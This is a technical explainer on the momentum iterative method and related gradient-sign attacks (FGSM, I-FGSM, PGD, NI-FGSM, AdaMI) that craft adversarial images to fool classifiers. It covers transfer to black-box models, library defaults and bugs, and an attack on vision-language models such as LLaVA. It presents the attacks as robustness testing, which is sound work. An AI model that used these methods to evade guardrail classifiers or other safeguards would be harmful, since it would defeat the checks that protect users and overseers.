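# The Momentum Iterative Method: Adversarial Perturbations in Robustness Testing of Classifiers and Language-Model Guardrails

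## Background: classifiers, small perturbations and gradient-sign attacks

The momentum iterative method (MIM) is an algorithm for testing the robustness of image classifiers. It alters an image slightly, over about ten steps, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. The altered image often fools other classifiers too, including ones whose inner workings the tester cannot inspect. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM. Testers of guardrails, the separate classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of a language model, face the related problem of measuring how easily a small, deliberate change to the input produces a wrong answer.

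Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, labeled a picture of a mountain landscape "Alps" with a probability of 94.39%. After Dong and colleagues altered the picture with ten steps of the momentum iterative method, the classifier labeled it "dog" with a probability of 99.99%. It labeled an altered picture of a puffer fish "crab" with a probability of 100.00%. In their experiments, they changed each pixel value by at most 16 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. Each altered picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong output.

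### Labels, loss and gradient

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a label. For a colour photograph, $x$ is a long list of brightness values, one for each pixel in each colour channel. A neural network first computes a score for every possible label. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

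Here $l_i$ is the logit of label $i$. The network's prediction is the label with the highest probability.

The cross-entropy loss, $J(x,y) = -\log p_y$, is the usual measure of how wrong the network is about an image $x$ with correct label $y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to that label. For the mountain picture, the network gives "Alps" a probability of 94.39%, so the loss is about 0.06. Once it gives "dog" 99.99%, less than 0.02% is left for "Alps", and the loss is above 8.5.

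The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x J(x,y)$, has one entry for each brightness value in the image. An entry of 0.5 means that a tiny increase in the corresponding brightness value raises the loss by half as much, and a negative entry means that the increase lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes this gradient in the same way that it computes the gradient used to adjust the network's weights during training. An attack uses the input gradient to adjust the image while keeping the weights fixed.

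### The attack as a constrained problem

With these pieces, the attack is an optimisation problem. Find the image $x^*$ that makes the loss as large as possible while staying close to the original:

$$\max_{x^*} J(x^*, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The maximum norm, $\|\cdot\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 16 permits every value in the image to change by up to 16. The main alternative is the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, which permits a large change to a few values if the rest hardly change. If all $N$ values change by $\varepsilon$, the $L_2$ norm is $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, which is why Dong and colleagues set their $L_2$ budget at $16\sqrt{N}$. Every change within 16 per value satisfies this budget, but so do many changes that move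 some values much further.

The choice of 16 comes from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which limited most of its experiments to budgets of 16 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all, and the attacks still cause many errors. Both norms only approximate what a person would notice.

The problem above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the tester picks a label $y^*$ in advance and minimises $J(x^*, y^*)$ instead. The difference matters on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, because many of the categories are similar. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that an untargeted attack there may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

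Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, which the tester has in the white-box setting and lacks in the black-box setting. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) divides the black-box setting by whether the tester can send the model inputs and see its outputs. A tester who cannot do this can only make the adversarial example on another model and hope that it also works on the model under test. The model that supplies the gradients is called the surrogate, the model under test is the victim, and success on a victim other than the surrogate is transfer. The US standards institute NIST (2025) still organises its taxonomy of these attacks around white-box access, black-box access and transferability.

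### From the first attacks to a single step

Attacks that evade classifiers are older than deep learning. By 2004 researchers had noted that spammers could get past simple filters by padding their messages with innocent words, and by 2013 Battista Biggio and others had used gradients to attack more complex classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and reported finding them in deep networks. They fixed a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change $r$, in the $L_2$ norm, for which $f(x+r) = l$, rather than fixing a limit on the size of the change and raising the loss. Because this problem is too hard to solve exactly, they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the label $l$, and searched over the weight until the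 classifier assigned that label.

Changes that were hard to see could make AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". Ordinary noise had no comparable effect. Handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them still got the right label about half the time. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different architecture, or networks trained on entirely different images, so the weakness could not be just an accident of one training run.

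L-BFGS was slow, however, and because it looked for the smallest possible change, Kurakin and colleagues noted in their competition report, rounding the pixels to 8 bits was sometimes enough to undo the attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with one formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

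Every value in the image moves by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, regardless of the size of the gradient entry.

Throwing that information away looks wasteful, but under the maximum norm it is the best possible step if the loss is linear. Write $g$ for the gradient and $\delta$ for the change to the image. A linear loss satisfies

$$J(x + \delta, y) = J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

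and the budget limits each $\delta_i$ separately to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Spending the full budget on one pixel takes nothing away from another. Each term in the sum is therefore largest when $\delta_i = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g_i)$, where it equals $\varepsilon |g_i|$, and the total gain is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. No other permitted change can beat it.

If three pixels have gradient entries 0.5, −0.1 and 0.02, and each has a budget of 2, the sign step is (2, −2, 2) and raises the loss by 1.24. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled until its largest entry reaches the budget, is (2, −0.4, 0.08) and raises the loss by 1.04. Under the $L_2$ norm, the pixels share one budget instead, and the proportional step, $\varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$, is best.

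The same sum explains how invisible changes can have a large effect. If there are $n$ entries with average size $m$, the gain is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the sign step is the most damaging change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after an FGSM step with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white.

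From this they concluded that deep networks, too, are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as generally accepted. Later measurements count against it. If it were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie in a single region where the network's output is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that they lie in different linear regions, and that the network is markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM is still useful, but it takes a single long step, and the gradient may change well before that step ends.

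### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take shorter steps and compute the gradient again after each. Kurakin and colleagues did this in their physical-world paper. Their basic iterative method, also called iterative FGSM or I-FGSM, starts from the original image, $x_0 = x$, and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The clipping function pulls back any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or has left the range from 0 to 255. With a step size of 1 and a budget of 16, their rule gave 20 steps, enough to reach the edge of the budget with a few to spare. For a targeted attack the plus sign becomes a minus and the target label replaces the correct one. As a target they often took the label that the network considered least likely for the image.

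The extra steps made the attack more effective on the model used to compute the gradients. FGSM cut the accuracy of Inception v3 by about half even at the smallest budgets, but did little further damage until the budget passed 32. The basic iterative method did more damage than FGSM at every budget below 48, and the version that targets the least likely label made the model misclassify most images with a fairly small budget.

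Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random start. Their attack, known as projected gradient descent or PGD, begins at a random point within the budget and then repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ moves a point outside that set to the nearest point inside it. Under the maximum norm this projection is the same operation as clipping. The name is a poor one, as Kurakin and colleagues complained, because projected gradient descent is also the name of a much more general technique and the older iterative attack projects in just the same way. Only the starting point differs.

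The random start lets a tester run the attack many times on one image and compare the outcomes. Mądry and colleagues did this from 100,000 starting points for each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses. If so, resistance to PGD implies resistance to that class of attacks. The evidence comes from two small datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, and the conjecture does not cover attacks that search in other ways.

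Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. In the same paper, Mądry and colleagues described it as a problem with two layers. The inner layer is the attack, which maximises the loss over permitted changes to the image, and the outer layer minimises the resulting loss over the model's weights. The defence depends heavily on the strength of the inner attack. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained an ImageNet model on one-step examples. At a budget of 16, it classified 73.9% of one-step examples correctly, almost as many as clean images, but only 1.5% of examples from the iterative least-likely-label attack, so testing with FGSM alone would have missed the weakness. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) traced the failure to a degenerate solution of one-step training, a case of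 gradient masking in which a linear approximation of the model's loss is no longer reliable.

### Counting successes

Such figures report either robust accuracy or attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the attacked model misclassifies, but the way it is calculated varies because models also make mistakes without an attack.

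Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 clean images right and still classifies 50 of those correctly after an attack, while the 20 it first got wrong stay wrong. Its robust accuracy is 50%. The attack success rate is 50% when measured over all 100 images, but 37.5% (30 of 80) when measured over only the images the classifier first got right. Dong and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by choosing 1,000 images that all seven of their models classified correctly before the attack.

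### Strength against transfer

By 2017 iterative attacks were clearly stronger in the white-box setting, but the ranking seemed to reverse when the attacker had no access to the target model's gradients. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial examples on one copy of Inception v3, the surrogate, with a budget of 16, and tested them on a second copy that differed only in its random initial weights and the order of its training examples. They counted how many examples fooled the second copy, both among those that had fooled the surrogate and among all of them.

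| Attack | Error on the surrogate | Error on the victim, only examples that fooled the surrogate | Error on the victim, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 100% | 13% | 32% |

The attack that succeeded every time on the surrogate had the lowest success rate on the victim. Its 32% in the last column overstates its effect, since a normal Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images.

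The results for FGSM and I-FGSM are closer, and the gap depends on which examples are counted. Across all the pairs of different models that Kurakin and colleagues tried, FGSM led by 10 to 21 percentage points among examples that had fooled the surrogate, and by 1 to 10 points among all examples. Counting only those that fooled the surrogate favours FGSM because it excludes the many FGSM examples that did not. Under a stricter standard, in which the victim errs only if the correct label is missing from its top five predictions, FGSM still led by 28% to 17% among all examples for the pair in the table.

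Dong and colleagues used a cleaner set of images and found the same pattern, with some exceptions. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, FGSM fooled that model 72.3% of the time and I-FGSM 100% of the time. The same examples fooled Inception v4, a related model, 28.2% and 22.8% of the time, respectively. FGSM transferred better in ten of the twelve pairings of normally trained models, and I-FGSM in the other two.

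Neither attack was satisfactory for someone testing a model from outside. FGSM produced examples that transferred fairly well to other models but were often too weak to fool even the surrogate, while I-FGSM produced strong examples that relied too much on the surrogate's peculiarities. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit, much as a model can overfit its training data, but they did not test the idea. Dong and colleagues adopted this explanation and added that FGSM "underfits" because the loss is not linear over so long a step. They argued that I-FGSM, in contrast, climbs greedily into a local maximum that other models need not share. They kept the small steps but took the direction of each from a running sum of the gradients so far, which is the momentum in the method's name.

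## Running the momentum iterative method step by step

Dong and colleagues wrote the method as a short loop. The tester supplies an image $x$ with its correct label $y$, a classifier with its loss function $J$, and three settings: the budget $\varepsilon$, the number of steps $T$ and the decay factor $\mu$, which sets the weight of earlier gradients. The loop updates two arrays of the same size, the image and an accumulator $g$ that holds the running sum of gradients.

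1. Set the step size to $\alpha = \varepsilon / T$.
2. Fill the accumulator with zeros, $g_0 = 0$, and start from the original image, $x_0 = x$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
4. Divide this gradient by its $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and add the result to $\mu$ times the old accumulator.
5. Move every brightness value by $\alpha$, up where the accumulator is positive and down where it is negative.
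6. Go back to line 3 until the loop has taken $T$ steps, then return the last image.

In symbols, lines 4 and 5 are

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

MIM needs one gradient per step, as I-FGSM does, so it adds no computation in the network. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) timed ten-step runs of both attacks on the image classifier ResNet-34. I-FGSM took 20.7 seconds and MIM took 20.9 seconds.

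### An example with two pixels

This example uses a two-pixel image, a budget of 16 and ten steps, so $\alpha = 1.6$, with $\mu = 1$. We assume the first three normalised gradients are (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, −0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). The table tracks the total change to each pixel under each attack.

| Step | Normalised gradient | Change under I-FGSM | Accumulator | Change under MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
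| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (1.6, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1.6, 1.6) |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (3.2, 0) | (1.3, 0.1) | (3.2, 3.2) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (4.8, 1.6) | (1.9, 0.5) | (4.8, 4.8) |

The two attacks first differ at the second step. I-FGSM uses only the current gradient, which is negative for the second pixel, so it undoes its first change to that pixel. In MIM the earlier 0.4 outweighs the new −0.3, so the pixel keeps rising. The example gives both attacks the same three gradients to make them comparable. In a real run, their images would differ after the second step, and so would their third gradients.

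### What goes wrong without each line

Resetting the accumulator to zero before each image matters when one program attacks many images in turn. If the accumulator still held (0, −1) from the previous image, its second entry would be −0.6, −0.9 and −0.5 over the three steps, and the second pixel would end at −4.8 instead of 4.8. The attack would produce a plausible-looking image within the budget, so the tester would have no warning of the error.

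The loop must also compute a fresh gradient at every step. If it reused the first one, all ten steps would point the same way and the result would be the FGSM image.

Dong and colleagues normalised the gradients because they noticed that their scale varied from step to step. Much of this variation comes from the cross-entropy loss, whose derivative with respect to the correct label's logit is $p_y - 1$. For the mountain picture labeled "Alps", the derivative is −0.056 before the attack and almost −1 after it, about 18 times as large. The gradient with respect to the pixels tends to grow along with it. Without normalisation, the late gradients, computed after the classifier has already changed its answer, would outweigh the early ones. In the two-pixel example, if the second gradient were ten times as large, (7, −3), and the loop skipped normalisation, the accumulator's second entry would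 be 0.4, then −2.6, then −2.2, and the second pixel would end at −1.6. Dong and colleagues used the $L_1$ norm but noted that any other norm would work.

Writing $\hat g_i$ for the normalised gradient at step $i$ and working back through the loop shows what the decay factor does:

$$g_{t+1} = \sum_{i=0}^{t} \mu^{\,t-i} \, \hat g_i$$

With $\mu = 0$ the accumulator holds only the newest gradient, and normalising does not change its signs, so the attack is I-FGSM. With $\mu = 1$ the accumulator is the plain sum of all normalised gradients, and the step follows its sign. With $\mu = 0.5$ a gradient from three steps ago has one eighth the weight of the newest, and with $\mu$ above 1 the oldest gradients have the most weight. In the two-pixel example, the second pixel keeps rising at step 2 only if $0.4\mu$ exceeds 0.3, so any decay factor below 0.75 gives the same result as I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues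 used $\mu = 1$, close to the value at which transfer peaked in their tests.

Taking the sign makes each step large enough to be useful. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, and after normalisation their gradient entries have an average size of 1/150,528. A step of 1.6 times that gradient would move a typical value by about a hundred-thousandth of a brightness level. Taking the sign instead moves every value by 1.6 levels, however small its gradient entry, so a value whose gradients nearly cancel moves as far as one whose gradients all have the same sign.

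Setting $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$ keeps the image within the budget without clipping, since $T$ steps of $\varepsilon/T$ cannot add up to more than $\varepsilon$. However, the published loop does not keep brightness values between 0 and 255. A pixel that starts at 250 could end at 266, which an ordinary image file cannot store, so a working program has to clip values to that range.

This step size also means that a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all its steps go in the same direction. A step in the opposite direction reduces the pixel's total change by $2\alpha$, because the pixel misses one step forward and takes one step back. With a budget of 16 and ten steps, one opposite step leaves the pixel 12.8 from its original value, and five leave it where it started. MIM reverses direction less often than I-FGSM, so it tends to use more of the same budget. In the two-pixel example,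 the total change has an $L_2$ length of 6.8 under MIM and 5.1 under I-FGSM. Attacks compared at equal $\varepsilon$ may therefore move the image different $L_2$ distances from the original.

### The $L_2$ and targeted versions

Under an $L_2$ budget the accumulator stays the same and only the step changes. Instead of taking the sign, the attack scales the accumulator to length $\alpha$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \frac{g_{t+1}}{\|g_{t+1}\|_2}$$

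With $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$, the steps again cannot add up to more than the budget. The sizes of the accumulator's entries now affect the step, as well as their signs. For the accumulator (1.9, 0.5) and a step of 1.6, the sign version moves the pixels by (1.6, 1.6) and the $L_2$ version by about (1.55, 0.41). Dong and colleagues called the $L_2$ version MI-FGM, dropping the S for "sign".

The targeted version accumulates the normalised gradients of $J(x_t, y^*)$, where $y^*$ is the target label, and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Making a model give one particular wrong label is harder than making it give any wrong label. For their targeted tests, Dong and colleagues tripled the perturbation budget to 48 and took 20 steps. The resulting examples produced the target label more than 99% of the time on the surrogates, but far less often on other models.

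In the paper, Equation 11 for the targeted version has a misprint. Its numerator contains the loss $J(x_t^*, y^*)$ instead of the gradient of the loss. Because the loss is a single positive number, a program that followed the equation literally would add the same positive amount to every entry of the accumulator, and then subtract $\alpha$ from every pixel at every step. The picture would become uniformly darker, whatever the target label.

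### How libraries implement it

Most testers use a library instead of writing the loop themselves, and not all libraries use the published settings by default. Torchattacks is a collection of attacks for PyTorch, and ARES is a robustness library from Tsinghua University. Both take brightness values between 0 and 1, so a budget of 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 becomes 16/255. The table converts their default settings back to the usual scale. The last column gives the combined length of all the steps as a multiple of the budget. The decay factor is 1 in every row.

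| Source | Budget | Step size | Steps | Total step length ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 1 |
| Torchattacks | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 |
| ARES | 4 | 1 | 20 | 5 |

Neither library ties the step size to the budget, so a step could carry a pixel past the budget's limit. Both libraries therefore clip the image to the budget, and then to the range from 0 to 1, after every step. With either set of defaults, a pixel reaches the limit after four steps in the same direction, and a pixel that reverses early can still reach it. The accumulator keeps growing while the pixel is at the limit, so the pixel turns back only when the accumulated sum changes sign. This attack differs somewhat from the published one, although both are called MI-FGSM.

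Fixed defaults can also weaken a test. The usage example in the Torchattacks documentation sets the budget, the number of steps and the decay factor but leaves the step size at its default of 2/255. If a tester copied the example and raised the budget to 32/255, the ten steps could change any pixel by at most 20/255. The attack could not use the full budget, and the classifier would look more robust than it is.

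The libraries also differ in how they normalise. ARES divides each image's gradient by its $L_1$ norm, as in the paper, while Torchattacks divides by the mean absolute value of the entries. For an image with $N$ values, the mean absolute value is the $L_1$ norm divided by $N$, so every normalised gradient in Torchattacks is $N$ times as large. The accumulator starts at zero and only adds up these gradients, so it too is $N$ times as large at every step:

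$$\text{sign}(N g_{t+1}) = \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The adversarial images are therefore identical, apart from rounding. The factor also cancels in the $L_2$ version, because that step divides by the accumulator's length.

If a library divided every gradient in a batch by one common norm, an image's adversarial example would depend on which other images the tester processed with it. For example, if one image's gradient grew while the others stayed the same, its late steps would get more weight. Torchattacks and ARES avoid this by computing a separate norm for each image.

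A gradient of exactly zero is a rarer problem. It can occur when a classifier is so confident that the computer rounds the probability of the correct label to 1. ARES adds $10^{-16}$ to the norm to avoid dividing by zero. Torchattacks has no such guard in its MI-FGSM code, so the division gives an undefined value. That value stays in the image's accumulator for the rest of the run, and later gradients can no longer affect the attack.

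The names can also confuse a tester who wants I-FGSM as a baseline. Foolbox's documentation, in *Gradient-based attacks*, gives PGD without a random start as another name for the basic iterative method, and CleverHans' *attacks module* builds its version on a PGD class. Anyone who reports that MIM beat "PGD" should say whether PGD started from a random point.

A bug can also make a library run the attack without momentum. In April 2024, the GitHub user eliegoudout (2024), in *Attack > Evasion > Momentum Iterative Method*, reported such a bug in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another widely used library. The code relied on a function to update the momentum variable in place, but under TensorFlow the variable did not change. The user concluded that the momentum attack was "actually only BIM" and suggested adding a test with a different decay value.

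A tester can check the momentum accumulator in any library in minutes. With $\mu = 0$, the same step size and no random start, the momentum attack should produce the same images as I-FGSM. With $\mu = 1$, it should produce different images on any ordinary set of photographs. If both settings give identical images, the accumulator is not working.

### Looking ahead before each step

MIM computes the gradient at the current image and then adds it to the momentum. The Nesterov variant, NI-FGSM, which Lin and others published in 2020, first moves a trial copy of the image along the accumulator and computes the gradient there:

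$$x_t^{\text{trial}} = x_t + \alpha \mu \, g_t$$

The rest of the loop is unchanged. The idea comes from Yurii Nesterov's accelerated gradient method of 1983. If the momentum is about to carry the image past a peak in the loss, the gradient at the trial point points back toward it, so the attack can change direction a step earlier.

The choice of normalisation matters here because the formula uses the accumulator rather than its sign. The accumulator starts at zero, so the first trial copy is the original image. With the $L_1$ norm, on an image of 150,528 values, the second trial copy differs from the current image by less than a hundred-thousandth of a step per value on average. The gradient there is almost the same, so the variant is practically MIM. The Torchattacks version divides by the mean absolute value instead, so its second trial copy lies a full step away on average. If the gradients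 keep pointing the same way, the last trial copy lies up to nine steps away. With the default settings that is 18/255, more than twice the budget. The code clips the adversarial image but not the trial copy, so the gradient may come from a point that the attack could never return.

NI-FGSM's measured benefit over MIM is small. Tao and colleagues generated adversarial examples on ResNet-34 and tested them on seven other classifiers, where NI-FGSM's success rates were 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points higher than MIM's. When they used three surrogates at once, NI-FGSM did worse than MIM on all three held-out classifiers, by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

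### Whether sign steps converge

Some researchers object to the sign function because it fixes the length of each step. This prevents the method from converging, or getting arbitrarily close to the best attainable value, however long it runs. If the best value for a pixel is 20.8 and each step is 1.6, the pixel can jump between 20.0 and 21.6 forever. Zhu (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, found that more than half of the signs in the perturbation were still changing at the end of a run, and proposed shortening the steps when the signs fluctuate.

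Shorter steps alone do not always help, because the sign function also discards the relative sizes of the gradient entries. Consider a loss over two pixel values,

$$J(a,b) = -0.1\,|a+b| - |a-b|$$

which has a single peak at $a = b = 0$. At the point (3, 1) the gradient is (−1.1, 0.9). A sign step lowers $a$ and raises $b$ by the same amount, so their sum stays at 4. Once $b$ is larger than $a$, the gradient becomes (0.9, −1.1), the next step reverses the previous one, and the sum is still 4. The attack never reaches the peak, whatever the step length. A step proportional to the gradient would lower the sum a little each time. Momentum offers a partial remedy in this case, since the two gradients add up to (−0.2, −0.2) and the accumulator can then push both values down. That is no general guarantee, however.

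In their 2024 conference paper *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, Long, Tao and colleagues also objected to MIM's constant momentum weight. The usual convergence proofs need the weight to either fall steadily towards 0 or rise steadily towards 1, unless they make strong assumptions about the loss.

Their replacement for the sign starts from a simple identity. For any nonzero entry, $\text{sign}(g) = g/\sqrt{g^2}$, so a sign step divides each entry by its own size. Dividing instead by the root of an average over past squared gradients lets the step vary in length. In the two-pixel example, the second pixel's first two gradients are 0.4 and −0.3. The sign gives −1 for the second step, while the adaptive rule gives

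$$\frac{-0.3}{\sqrt{(0.4^2 + 0.3^2)/2}} \approx -0.85$$

so the pixel moves back a little less. Long and colleagues combined this rule with a momentum term that repeats part of the previous move. They set the weight of that term at each step from the sizes of the two latest gradients, and called the attack AdaMSI-FGM.

The experiments compared the new attack with MIM on four surrogates and seven victims. On the adversarially trained victims, the new attack did better in all 12 pairings, by 0.4 to 5.4 percentage points. On the normally trained victims, it won six of 12 pairings, tied one and lost five by up to 6.1 points. On the surrogates themselves, it did worse than MIM every time, by 0.6 to 2.8 points. This is a problem for the convergence argument, because a better optimiser ought to help most on the surrogate. The experiments also used a constant $\alpha$, but the proof requires one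 that shrinks during the run.

Tao and colleagues, a group that includes two of the same researchers, stayed closer to MIM. Their attack, AdaMI, keeps its accumulator and replaces the sign with an average over the accumulator's own past squares:

$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + (1-\beta)\, g_{t+1}^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}\left\{ x_t + \alpha_t \frac{g_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}}} \right\}$$

The squares and the division apply to each pixel value separately, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight earlier steps have in the average. With $\beta = 0$, the fraction is the sign of the accumulator, so the step is the same as MIM's.

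AdaMI has a convergence proof, but its conditions differ from those of an actual attack. The proof assumes that the loss is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, throughout the permitted region. The justification given is that the region is small. In networks such as ResNet-34, however, the logits are linear within small regions of the input, and the cross-entropy of linear logits curves upwards or stays flat. The proof also applies to the average of all the images produced along the way, while the attack returns the last one.

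The proof also requires the momentum weight to shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ at each step. In the experiments $\lambda$ was 0.999, so after ten steps the weight would have fallen by only about 1%. With that value, the factor $1/(1-\lambda)^2$ in the proof's bound is a million, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a run of ten steps.

The evidence for AdaMI is therefore empirical. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, AdaMI beat MIM on all seven other classifiers in the main comparison, by 0.4 to 4.3 percentage points. Its images also differed more from the originals. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ, was 34.6 for AdaMI and 30.3 for MIM, so some of the gain may come from a more visible change rather than a better direction.

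Both attacks fooled the surrogate every time, so that comparison cannot show which is the better optimiser. A white-box test on two models that answer questions about pictures was better able to show a difference. MIM cut the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 47.3% to 20.9%, and AdaMI cut it to 18.5%. Across both models and two ways of posing the questions, AdaMI lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.1 points more than MIM did. Convergence matters more in white-box testing, where the tester wants to find the model's worst result, than in transfer attacks, where raising the surrogate's loss is only a means of fooling another model. Tao and colleagues acknowledged that transfer depends on much besides how well the attack optimises.

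Other proposals change the accumulator without addressing convergence. *Enhancing the transferability of adversarial attacks* describes majority-vote gradient scaling, which rescales the momentum at each pixel according to how consistent that pixel's past gradients have been. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AggMo-Enhanced Momentum Attack*, argued that no single decay factor suits both short and long trends in the gradients. Their attack keeps several accumulators with different decay factors and steps along a weighted combination of them. At the second step of the two-pixel example, decay factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 give the second pixel accumulated values of −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. With equal weights, the average is −0.1 and the pixel moves down, as under I-FGSM. With enough weight on the accumulator whose decay factor is 1, the pixel would move up, as under MIM. Li and colleagues reported that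 adding the combination to existing momentum attacks, including MIM and NI-FGSM, significantly improved transfer.

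## Choosing the perturbation size, number of steps and momentum weight

Testers set the perturbation budget first because it defines what counts as a small change. The number of steps, the step size and the decay factor then determine how effective the attack is within that budget.

### The budget

Transfer studies usually allow perturbations of up to 16/255. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used that limit to benchmark transfer attacks, with ten steps of 1.6/255. White-box leaderboards such as RobustBench use 8/255 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

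Transfer studies need the larger budget because transfer is much harder. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports a white-box attack on an undefended ResNet-50 that recognises 200 species of bird. A budget of 1/255 cut the model's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15%. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MIM examples made on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 had an average success rate of 42.9% over eight models, including the surrogate itself. If MIM fooled the surrogate every time, its average success rate on the other seven was about 35%.

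The robust accuracy of a model that resists attack can depend heavily on the perturbation budget, so the figure is hard to interpret without it. Redgrave and Czajka also tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and its robust accuracy was 80% at 1/255, 76% at 2/255, 66% at 4/255 and 46% at 8/255.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the size of a change in decibels. It compares the largest possible brightness value, 255, with the mean squared change (MSE):

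$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

If every value moves by the full budget of $\varepsilon$ levels, the mean squared change is $\varepsilon^2$ and the formula becomes $20 \log_{10}(255/\varepsilon)$. A budget of 16 gives $20 \log_{10}(15.94) \approx 24$ dB, a budget of 8 gives about 30 dB, and a budget of 4 gives about 36 dB. Each halving adds about 6 dB. The PSNR is higher if some values move by less, so about 24 dB is the lowest PSNR possible with a budget of 16/255.

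Real attacks stay somewhat above that minimum. Dai and colleagues measured 26.9 dB for MIM and 28.6 dB for PGD at 16/255. By the formula, MIM changed a typical value by about 11.5 levels and PGD by about 9.5, so MIM used more of the same budget, as in the two-pixel example.

### Whether people can see the change

Papers on transfer attacks often call these changes imperceptible. Studies with human viewers give that word little support at 16/255.

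Redgrave and Czajka showed 50 bird photographs to each of 330 people and asked whether each one had been altered. Most people spotted the change at 4/255, and over 80% did at 8/255, which is half the usual transfer budget. The participants had seen examples of altered pictures beforehand, which made the task easier. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared originals and altered copies side by side. They rated the difference 1 if it was invisible, 2 if it was visible but not annoying, and 3 if it was annoying. The mean rating was below 2 for budgets up to 8, and above 2.5 for 16 and 32.

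A more recent result looks better for attackers. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reported that viewers identified 42% of altered images at a perturbation budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. Half of the test images were clean, so these rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often viewers called a clean image altered.

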